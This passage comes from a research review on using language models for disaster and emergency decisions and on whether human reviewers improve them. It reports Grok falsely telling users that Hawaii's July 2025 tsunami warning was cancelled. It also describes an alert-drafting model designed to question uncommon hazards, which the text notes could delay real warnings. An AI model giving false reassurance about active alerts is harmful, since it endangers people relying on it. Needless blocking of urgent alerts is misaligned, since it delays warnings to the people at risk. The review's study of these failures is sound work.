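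No human approved these decisions, though ordinary software blocked pumping more than an hour before the expected rain. The result reasonably supports automation where acting early does little harm. It doesn't show that the language model was responsible for the gain, because the existing rules don't use warnings. A simple rule that started the pumps an hour before any warned storm might have done nearly as well, and Tian and colleagues don't report testing one. Four models also performed about equally. Every storm came with a warning, so the replay doesn't show what happens when a warning is wrong or never arrives.

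Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Community HydroAgent*, tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict the size of floods on the South Yamhill River in Oregon. The model compared each flood's rainfall and ground wetness with those of past floods, then gave a likely range for the peak flow and the total volume. The test covered 14 floods from 2020 to 2024 that were not in the model's library of past cases. The peak flow was within the predicted range, or within 5% of it, in 10 of these floods, and the volume was in 11.

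The model's worst mistake came in a larger test with 129 floods. The flood of February 1996 peaked at 1,326 cubic metres per second, nearly twice as high as any other. The model had no similar flood to compare it with, which is the rare-event problem, and badly underestimated it. The system pauses three times for a forecaster's approval, and an experienced forecaster might have raised the estimate. But the hit rates describe the ranges the model proposed, so they don't show whether a forecaster would have done so.

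One replay scored human forecasters on the same test as the models. *AgentCaster* (Chen, 2025) gave models the forecast maps for 40 days in March and April 2025 and asked them to mark areas at risk of tornadoes. The score measures how well those areas overlap with a risk map drawn afterwards from tornado reports. The official forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center scored 18.31%, and the best model, GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, scored 8.51%. These models are more than a year old, so the gap may have closed.

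On 22 of the 40 days, the later map showed no significant risk. Chen's figures imply that the human forecasters marked some risk on 11 of those days, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 16, and OpenAI's o3 on all 22. A forecast of a 2% risk isn't wrong just because no tornado appears, so some of these false alarms were probably justified. But the figures show that zero false alarms is an unrealistic standard for tornado forecasts. They also show that a model's false-alarm rate is more informative when compared with a human rate, which Fadurudeen's study doesn't include.

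A replay also needs a correct answer to compare with, and for response decisions the historical record may not supply one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, had models estimate daily staffing and costs for five California wildfires of 2020, and scored the estimates against incident reports. Adding local data on terrain, weather and population helped; without it, the models kept staffing high on one fire long after it had died down. But the reports record how many people commanders sent, which may be more or fewer than the fire needed. Scored the same way, a system replaying the Eaton Fire would be marked correct for sending west Altadena's first evacuation orders at 3:25 a.m., as late as officials did.

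Fadurudeen avoided this problem by asking only whether the reply took account of an official alert. He didn't test whether a human reviewer would have caught the errors, because Stormwise's advice goes straight to the user. An emergency manager with the Weather Service's page open would probably spot a false reassurance at once, while one who relied on the assistant for alerts would have nothing to check it against. Researchers could test this by mixing the 57 saved false reassurances with sound advice, showing all the replies to duty officers with and without the alerts on screen, and counting how many of the false reassurances the officers caught.

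## Experiments on whether human reviewers improve the decision

Fadurudeen's replay recorded 57 false reassurances, but it didn't show how many a duty officer would have caught. Expert ratings and benchmarks don't show this either, because they grade only the model's answer. To find out whether a reviewer improves the decision, researchers have to compare the person alone, the model alone, and the two together on the same cases. Few have done this with emergency managers or infrastructure planners. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and online volunteers, so applying it to a flood takes some guesswork.

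### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported scores for humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

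People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Someone could therefore cite these experiments as evidence either that AI helps experts or that experts hold the AI back.

When people were better than the AI, the human-AI team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

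One group of researchers ran the same design on several tasks, which makes the pattern easier to see. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the hotel reviews. The bird teams got close to that ceiling, while the hotel teams did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a hydrologist may be an excellent reviewer of a model weaker than they are, but a poor reviewer of a later version that outperforms them.

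The effect of teaming also depended on the type of task. It was negative when teams chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed positive when they created something (g = 0.19, which could be chance). Choosing evacuation zones is closer to the first kind of task, and drafting a hazard plan is closer to the second.

Most of those systems were not language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the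 individual numbers may well be wrong, but the similar result from an almost entirely different set of studies is reassuring.

Requiring a team of a person and a model to beat the better of the two working alone is a demanding standard. If the person and the model are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any single experiment, and the team is then compared with the higher score. This probably exaggerates the team's shortfall somewhat. An agency also has to choose an arrangement before it knows whether the person or the model is better.

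### Physicians with a language model

Medicine has the best experiments on professionals who use language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and left others with their usual resources. Access to the model made little difference. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, which recounts the trial of 50 physicians, the median score was 76% in the group with the model and 74% in the group without it, though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

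Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases with a different procedure in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). The physician and a customised GPT-4 each analysed the case. The model then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after giving their own answer, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either score physicians achieved with its help.

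So the procedure mattered a great deal, since the physicians now gained 7 to 10 points. But there was still no sign that they improved on the model's average score. Some scores also fell despite the average gain. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they consulted the model, and fell in 12.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports a much larger gap between AI and physicians. Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of case records from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The comparison didn't include physicians working with the system, so it doesn't measure how a reviewer would have changed the system's accuracy. But if the pattern in the pooled experiments holds, a gap that large is a reason to expect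 that physicians free to overrule the system would lower its accuracy.

### How often reviewers follow wrong advice

Average scores don't show what happens when the model is wrong, which is when an agency most needs its reviewer. *From Text to Trust* (2025) gives the usual measure:

over-reliance = decisions that match the AI's wrong answer / all cases where the AI is wrong

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. When GPT-4 gave a single wrong diagnosis, the radiologists' answer matched it 25% to 31% of the time if it came with little or no explanation, and 30% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 instead gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, radiologists matched its wrong first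 choice 63% to 80% of the time.

That is a large range for a change of format, and planning tools often produce this kind of annotated list. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so one or two unusual cases could change these figures a lot. Some of the radiologists would have made the same mistakes without any advice, and the formula counts those mistakes as over-reliance.

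Experienced reviewers seem less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice, but it still makes them much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

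In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of ratings for teaching videos, experts checked a language model's ratings after researchers planted errors in them. The experts caught 44% of the errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. By the earlier formula for review, if every objection had changed the result, these experts would have reduced errors only if the model was wrong more than about 19% of the time. But they often recognised a bad rating without changing their own.

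Other experiments report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated from tissue images whether a measure was above a 25% threshold, then saw advice from an AI that was not a language model. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure can't be compared directly with the radiologists' 25% to 80%, because the 560 include all the assessments where the advice was right. The experts corrected a wrong judgement after good advice 29 times, so on that threshold, switching to the AI's view did slightly more harm than good.

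People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Wrong advice swayed 3.9% of the cadets' decisions and 9.0% of the public's, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. If the model is usually right, rejecting its correct advice may do more harm than following its wrong advice.

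It is unclear whether emergency managers would perform more like the cadets or the radiologists. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. Of the 13 studies it reviewed, nine found automation bias, but five of those nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did work that matched their own jobs. But the mammogram readers were experts at a familiar task, and they did badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency would therefore have to measure the bias in its own reviewers rather than borrow a figure from another field.

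*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag. Nearly all the figures above concern errors of commission, but errors of omission may matter more in a disaster. For example, if a summary of tonight's weather leaves out the flood warning, the officer reading it has no false statement to object to.

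### Two experiments about disasters

In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), 13 people from Oklahoma State University played a search-and-rescue computer game with and without a language model as coordinator. With the model, players rescued more victims per move and scored more points, but they didn't rescue significantly more victims in total.

Even the gain in efficiency is hard to interpret. The game showed the victims' health only when the player asked the model for guidance, and then for just five seconds, so the players may have benefited from the data rather than the advice. Eye tracking showed that players with the model looked more at the chat window. The "experts" kept scanning the map to check the model's guidance, while the "novices" tended to rely on it. But these labels came from tests of attention and visual search, not from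 experience of rescue work. The study also had no condition with deliberately wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the scanning would have caught any.

Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), in *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, report that their AI made the right decision 88% of the time, compared with 63% for people with experience of disasters. The paper's claim of "38.93% higher accuracy" is the relative increase, and the difference is about 25 percentage points.

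In the five-step task, participants judged whether a tweet and its photograph were informative, what kind of humanitarian issue they showed, and how severe the damage was. They then judged damage from a satellite image and from a drone image. The AI used image and text classifiers, not a language model. The classifiers gave each option a confidence score, and a second program, trained by trial and error, used those scores to choose.

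The 61 participants were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and only 12 stakeholders, meaning people involved in rescue or relief operations. The stakeholders scored 65.2% and the victims 65.8%, which suggests that the task didn't draw much on professional knowledge. None of the participants saw the classifiers' scores, because Dcruz and colleagues wanted to imitate officials who have to decide without analytical tools. The experiment therefore compares people who lacked this analysis to a program that had it. Always picking the classifiers' top choice scored 82%, so most of the AI's lead came from information the participants didn't have.

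The answer key also gave the AI an advantage. The researchers merged the damage categories differently at different steps, so a building with minor damage counted as "major damage" in a satellite image but as "no damage" in a drone image. The classifiers could learn this from thousands of labelled examples, but the people had a short tutorial and could lose the point even if they described the building accurately. Some of the AI's results are hard to reconcile, since it reportedly got a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios but averaged only 1.4.

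The result still matters, because sorting thousands of images quickly is useful after an earthquake, and software may well do it better than tired volunteers. But the experiment provides very little evidence about human review, because no one reviewed the classifiers' output. It would have been easy to add a group who saw the classifiers' scores before choosing, and this would have shown whether review improved the decisions.

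### Learning from weather forecasters

Weather forecasting is a better model for how to measure a person's contribution. Forecasters routinely start from a computer model's guidance and then issue their own forecast. If a weather service keeps both, it can compare them with what happened:

value added = 1 − (forecaster's average error / guidance's average error)

Suppose the guidance misses a hurricane's position by 100 miles on average. If the official forecast misses by an average of 95 miles, the value added by the forecaster is 5%. If it misses by 105 miles, the value added is −5%, and the service would have done better to publish the guidance unchanged.

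The guidance in this case comes from weather models, not language models. Conventional weather models calculate the motion of the atmosphere, and newer AI models learn to predict it from past data. Both produce numbers such as wind speed and pressure, so how well a forecaster does against them doesn't show how well anyone would review a page of written advice. Chen's tornado replay is a little more relevant because it tested language models, but the forecasters competed with the models rather than correcting them.

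An emergency office could copy the method, though the result would be harder to reproduce. The office would save the model's draft and the official's final version of each recommendation, then score both once the outcome is known. Forecasters get a new outcome every day, but a county may wait years for its next serious flood, so most of the cases would have to come from drills and replays of past events.

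### What helps reviewers do better

A common suggestion is to have people make their own judgement before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But relying less on a model improves the result only when the model is wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the model's answer first, and they scored 8.9% lower on the final diagnosis and next steps.

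The trial's design may explain part of this. Physicians who answered first then gave their answers to the model, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model seems to have anchored on the physician's answers. A county that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the officer's view out of the model's input until both are on record.

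Showing sources probably helps too. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more likely to reject a language model's wrong answers, while explanations made them rely on the model more. Findings on explanations are mixed. Step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explanations.

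*Trusting the Tool* describes a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone, which could reconcile some of these results. An officer can check an answer about active alerts in seconds if it links to the official list, but an engineer given three fluent paragraphs on why a levee is sound would have to redo much of the analysis to find any flaw.

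Reviewers also need time. Domfeh and Dancy's (2025) review of 51 studies, *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. People disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues then proposed giving people more time on cases where the AI is less confident. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. Both experiments used laboratory tasks, and it's unclear how far results from decisions made in seconds apply to the 25 minutes available in the Eaton Fire.

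Warnings about particular answers look promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two cues caused the improvement. A green light could also do harm if all three rating models miss the same error.

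### Sending people only the parts that need them

Since expert time is limited, an agency may get more from it by choosing what experts look at. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose a method they call dispatching. It divides each case into parts, has a language model score all of them, and asks a person to judge only a few. In its simplest form, the method ranks each part by

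value of asking = β² × V

Here V is how much experts' judgements of that part vary in ways the model's scores can't predict, and β is how strongly that variation affects the final outcome.

In the substation example, suppose (with invented numbers) that fire weather has a β of 1, but the model already predicts the expert's view of it well, so V is 0.5 and the value of asking is 0.5. The condition of the equipment has a β of only 0.5, but the model cannot predict what the engineer will find, so V is 4 and the value of asking is 1. The engineer should look at the equipment first, even though a given change in the weather rating matters more.

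Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI research conference, and divided each review into ten aspects. Using GPT-5-mini's scores plus human judgements on three aspects, they predicted a paper's average review score with a typical error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. The error was 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects and about 0.70 with the model's scores alone. When they only asked GPT-5-mini for a verdict, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected.

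An alternative, sending reviewers the parts where they will probably disagree most with the model, did worse because disagreement can be predictable. If a model always rates flood defences two points too high, software can subtract two without an engineer's review.

These results come from old reviews, and no reviewer took part in the test. A language model extracted the "human judgements" from the same reviews whose overall scores the researchers were trying to predict, which probably makes the method look better than it would in use. Matching past reviewers' decisions also doesn't show that the method leads to good ones. Tan and colleagues say the method must be studied with real reviewers before any consequential use.

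The method can also skip checks that would matter in a disaster. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human scores for it hardly varied and the method never chose it for a person to check. The same could happen with a dam's emergency spillway if inspectors had found it sound in every previous case. Tan and colleagues recommend having a person always check certain parts, chosen in advance, and giving a random sample of cases a full review. Always checking ethics added one question per paper and left the prediction error almost unchanged.

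## What has happened when agencies and the public used these systems

None of the experiments on human review took place during a real disaster. News reports and project descriptions cover real use but contain few measurements. A mistake involving a tsunami warning in July 2025 is the best documented, because the official messages are public and give exact times.

### The tsunami warning of July 29, 2025

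After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time, people around the Pacific went online for safety advice. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social media site X, repeatedly and falsely answered that officials had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning. One reply put the cancellation at 3:23 p.m. and added, "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe," according to *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, an SFGATE report reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

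The table compares this claim with the messages that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) sent to Hawaii's emergency managers. The last two times come from Maui Now (2025).

| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | The Center issues a tsunami watch and expects the first wave at 7:17 p.m. |
| 2:43 p.m. | The Center issues a warning for the whole state |
| **3:23 p.m.** | **Grok's time for the cancellation; no official message** |
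| 3:51, 5:10 and 6:39 p.m. | The Center continues the warning |
| 8:00 p.m. | The Center reports that waves are reaching Hawaii |
| 8:25 and 9:27 p.m. | The Center continues the warning |
| 10:38 p.m. | The Center downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 11:05 p.m. | Maui County lifts its evacuation |
| 8:58 a.m., July 30 | The advisory ends |

At 3:23 the warning had been in force for 40 minutes, and it remained so for another seven and a quarter hours. Grok's explanation that data had shown no significant waves was also wrong. The first wave was not due for almost four hours. One deep-ocean sensor had already recorded a rise of 3 feet, and the Center noted that waves are generally much larger at the coast. The highest reading in Hawaii was 5.7 feet above normal sea level, at Kahului on Maui at 8:09 p.m.

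This was clearly false reassurance, but Grok wasn't wrong every time. Four minutes after making the claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska. The SFGATE report doesn't give the clock time of either reply or explain why they differed. Grok could evidently produce the right answer, so the error probably wasn't caused by a complete lack of access to the alerts. An official who tested it with a single question might have received the correct answer and been satisfied.

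Users also reported that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that often appear above search results, gave wrong information about tsunami warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic, who had made a summary appear by adding "+ai" to the search, called it "dangerously wrong". The SFGATE report doesn't quote that summary, so readers can't compare it with the official record as they can Grok's reply. A Google spokesperson responded that Search updates quickly and now showed a dedicated alert to people looking up the tsunami.

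A correct summary of the alerts for the mainland could quickly have become wrong. In messages on a National Weather Service page, the National Tsunami Warning Center first placed the whole California coast under an advisory. About an hour later, it raised the stretch from Cape Mendocino to the Oregon border to a warning. A summary of the first alert would then have understated the danger in Crescent City, which lies on that stretch.

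Grok's error was dangerous, but Hawaii escaped major damage, and there is no record of anyone returning to the shore because of it. If the waves had been larger, corrections might not have helped much. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, points out that attention to a viral post can halve in under two hours, often before fact-checkers can respond. Grok replied to one complaint by promising to improve its accuracy.

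People made mistakes that day too. In an opinion column, Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argues that state officials warned too broadly. Sirens sounded every hour even on south shores, schools closed early and traffic came to a standstill. He says the Center had identified north- and west-facing harbours as the most exposed, and officials failed to pass this on. However, the Center warned in its messages to emergency managers that all shores were at risk, whichever way they faced, so officials who treated the whole state alike were following those messages.

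One county introduced an error by shortening a sentence. At 10:38 p.m. the Center wrote that it did not expect a "major tsunami" to strike Hawaii. Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua'i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025) omitted the word "major", so residents read that officials expected no tsunami at all, even though the first waves had arrived more than three hours earlier. The agency did tell evacuees not to return yet, which made the error much less dangerous. It seems wise to include a link to the original alert whenever a person or a program rewords it.

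### A hurricane graphic with the wrong expert behind it

In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot to make a graphic of where the storm might bring a "sting jet" of high winds, and published it. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that the graphic was inaccurate and that a meteorologist phoned Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, about it. Myers said the manager wanted people to focus on the risk to the county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

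The account is second-hand and doesn't identify the county or describe the error. The error may involve the term "sting jet," which is unusual for a Gulf Coast hurricane. Meteorologists mostly use it for a narrow stream of descending air that brings violent gusts in certain mid-latitude storms. It is also unclear whether the manager corrected the graphic or whether anyone made a worse decision because of it.

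No one reviewed Grok's answers before users saw them, but an emergency manager did review the Alabama graphic, as most builders of these systems recommend. He probably knew the county's roads and shelters very well, but that knowledge doesn't help anyone judge where a hurricane's strongest winds will reach the ground. He had also requested the picture to support a point he already believed. A reviewer in that position is more likely to check whether the picture makes the point than whether it is accurate.

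Publication by an emergency office would also have made the graphic more convincing. Before the storm made landfall, the head of Mobile County's emergency agency urged residents to get updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service (Duggins, 2026, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*). The advice was sensible, but many residents would reasonably count their own county's emergency office as a trusted source. Nothing suggests that Mobile County published the graphic.

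An instruction to "have an expert review it" is therefore incomplete unless it names the expertise. A single page of emergency advice can contain several claims that call for different reviewers:

| Claim | Who can check it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| A warning is in force | Any duty officer, or ordinary software | The official list of alerts |
| Wind or water will be worst here | A weather or flood forecaster | The latest forecast data |
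| These roads and shelters are usable | The emergency manager and transport staff | Current closures and capacity |
| This levee or substation will hold | An engineer who knows the structure | Design and inspection records |
| Residents will understand the message | Someone outside the office | Only the message itself |

Grok's mistake falls in the top row. Catching it required no special knowledge, and no team of experts could approve every reply a public chatbot gives during an emergency. Software that compares each claim about an alert with the official list could catch many more of these mistakes, if its connection to the list works.

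A forecaster needed to check the sting-jet graphic before the manager published it. Forecasters already advise local officials before hurricanes, so he could have asked one, though a forecaster may not have time when a hurricane is approaching. He could also have reposted an official wind graphic and added only a sentence about local shelters, which he was qualified to check.

### Alerts that AI helps to write

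Emergency managers have good reason to want help with public messages. Bittle writes that they tend to use jargon and leave out information because they assume the public already has it. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives an example from a simulated county after a train derailment. The message orders everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols", which apparently means that people in the danger zone should stay indoors. At about 370 characters, it is also too long for an American wireless alert, which allows 360 characters in its longer form and 90 in its shorter one.

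This job suits both the model and the reviewer. Language models are good at turning jargon into plain English, and ordinary software can count the characters. The emergency manager already knows where the derailment is and what people should do, so he or she mostly has to check that the new wording hasn't changed the facts. That is much easier than assessing a wind forecast, although the manager still has to read closely enough to notice if the model has dropped the "not" from "do not evacuate".

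Snair and colleagues list efficiency and clearer wording among the benefits of AI assistance, and say that concerns remain about accuracy, context and cultural sensitivity. They don't provide measurements. Snair has a commercial interest in the field. In the podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence for Crisis Planning and Support*, he describes founding a start-up that builds AI products for emergency planning.

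*Harnessing AI with Emergency Alerts and Warnings*, by the consultancy Guidehouse, describes a test in which a model drafted emergency alerts for St. Mary's County. The model had strict character limits and information about local hazards and residents. Researchers simulated an official typing a few hurried details, then compared the drafts with set criteria for a good alert. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can write a usable message, but it doesn't show whether residents would respond better or whether a tired official would catch a mistake.

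In the St. Mary's system, the model is supposed to question any request for an alert about a hazard that is uncommon in the county. This might stop a false alert caused by a typing error. But if the hazard is real, the extra question would delay an alert about the kind of hazard residents have the least experience with. A county could reduce the delay by letting the official confirm the hazard with one click.

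Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, describes research in which people often rated AI-generated emergency messages as more credible than human-written ones. That could save lives if the message is right, but it makes a wrong message more dangerous. The ratings don't show which messages were accurate.

A county could measure the benefit fairly cheaply during a drill. Half of the officials would draft alerts with the model and half without it, and someone would time them. Each resident would then read one alert and say whether it applied to their street and what they should do. Someone who knows the scenario's facts would count the errors. The results would show whether the model saves time but reduces accuracy, which ratings of clarity or credibility can't show.

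### Tools for analysts and planners

iMMAP, a humanitarian organisation, has gone further by trying its system in real crisis work. Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, describe an "AI situation room" built around a program called AISHA. It scans many sources, compares their evidence, proposes more than one interpretation, and attaches a confidence level to each judgement. It also lists its assumptions. Human analysts review its work at what Pizzini and colleagues call critical stages.

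The conference summary on AISHA reports that pilots in disaster and crisis settings supported rapid analysis and prioritisation. It also says that such systems can reduce mental overload and make judgements easier to trace. These benefits are plausible, especially traceability, since a reviewer can challenge specific assumptions once they are listed. But the summary gives no figures and doesn't say how often the analysts changed AISHA's conclusions.

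iMMAP could fill part of this gap because AISHA makes forecasts with stated confidence. Pizzini and colleagues call it a "superforecaster", a term that usually refers to people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. A common score in such contests is the Brier score:

score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose AISHA gives a 70% chance that floods will close a supply road within a week. The forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the road closes and 0.49 if it stays open. Lower scores are better. iMMAP could use this score to measure what its analysts add to AISHA's forecasts, much as a weather service can with its forecasters.

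A tool from Texas A&M University is designed to sort social media posts during disasters with a language model, so that officials can find storm updates, damage reports and requests for rescue more quickly. *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (Texas A&M University, 2026) reports that the researchers tested it on posts from past disasters that people had already labelled by hand. The system is still in development, and nobody has used it during an active disaster. Human checking has so far been limited to those labels, and any benefit to an emergency centre has yet to be shown.

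A field trial would have to measure how many rescue requests staff miss with the tool and without it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 posts include 100 requests for rescue, and the tool flags 295 posts, of which 95 are real requests. Staff now have to read 295 posts instead of 10,000, but they never see the other five requests. If they would otherwise have had time to read only half of the posts, they might have missed about 50, so the tool would be an improvement. If they could have read every post carefully, missing five would be much worse. Staff could also read a random sample of the posts the tool did not flag to estimate how many requests it was missing.

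*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) gives the most detailed account of people shaping a planning tool over time. The researchers worked with a university's emergency preparedness team from May 2024 to August 2025. The team had usually planned big events by revising the previous year's plan using reports on what went wrong. The researchers built a simulation of the graduation ceremony in which language models generated the crowd's behaviour. It grew to 13,000 simulated people who moved around, exchanged information and responded to different emergencies.

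The team distrusted the simulation at first. The researchers began with situations whose results the team could compare with reality, and revised the program over five rounds of feedback. They found an imperfect early version useful because it prompted the staff to explain roles and relationships that nobody had written down. This is a promising way to use local knowledge because the staff's corrections became part of the tool.

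The simulation eventually influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a good score on a stored test, because the team hadn't committed to using the results. But it doesn't show that the changes were improvements. The researchers present the simulation as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast, and cite concerns that such programs can give officials misplaced confidence. A drill comparing the old and new procedures could test whether people leave faster, though it couldn't fully reproduce the fear and confusion of a real emergency.

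### Incidents without a denominator

The Grok and Isaias cases show that these errors can happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the correct replies and graphics alongside the wrong ones. Fadurudeen could calculate a rate of false reassurance from his replay because he had saved every answer, including the good ones.

The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported AI harms, added 148 numbered incidents in May, June and July 2026, or about 49 a month. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) put the total for June and July 2025 at more than 60, or just over 30 a month. Both totals include fraud, privacy violations and other harms unrelated to disasters. The rise could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that more people used them, or that more people reported problems.

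Human review makes the counts even harder to interpret. If an agency uses a model N times, the expected number of reported incidents is roughly

reported incidents = N × e × (1 − d) × r

where e is the model's error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers correct, as in the earlier formula for review. The new term, r, is the share of the remaining errors that somebody notices and makes public.

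Counts of public incidents can make a less accurate model look safer, because they don't show how many errors reviewers caught. Suppose two counties each publish 1,000 machine-drafted messages, and half of the published errors come to light. The first county's model gets 10% of its messages wrong, but reviewers catch 95% of the errors, so the public hears about two or three. The second county's model gets only 1% wrong, but nobody reviews the messages, so the public hears about five. The first county has half as many public incidents even though its model makes ten times as many errors.

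The value of r also varies with the kind of mistake. Grok's replies were public, so users could post screenshots within minutes. The Alabama graphic came to light because a meteorologist phoned Myers, who told a journalist. Errors in a drainage plan surface slowly, and by the time they do, people may not know that a language model was involved. Published incidents therefore probably overrepresent errors in warnings relative to errors in planning.

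A related dispute in Seattle shows why officials shouldn't wait for incidents before evaluating a system. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), the city's fire department began using AI on live 911 medical calls in 2023 without addressing a 2019 memo that warned of bias based on accent, disability and race. Experts have called for the department to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. The case doesn't involve a natural hazard, and the system may not use a language model. But a caller whose accent led to a slower response would probably never find out why, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the system is fair.

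Incidents are more useful as test material. A developer could save the official tsunami messages as they stood at 3:23 p.m., ask a system in a hundred different ways whether Hawaii's warning was still active, and count the wrong answers. Repeating the test with the messages from 10:38 p.m. would show whether the system reports a real downgrade and still tells people to stay out of the water.

Agencies could also record the errors that reviewers catch and the total number of drafts. If two people review the same drafts separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they found 14 different errors, so about one probably got through.

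This estimate assumes that each reviewer finds errors independently of the other. In practice both will catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is likely to be higher. The problem is worse if they share a speciality. Two emergency managers might both have passed the sting-jet graphic, and the agency would then have recorded no error.

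## What emergency managers report about staffing, products and trust

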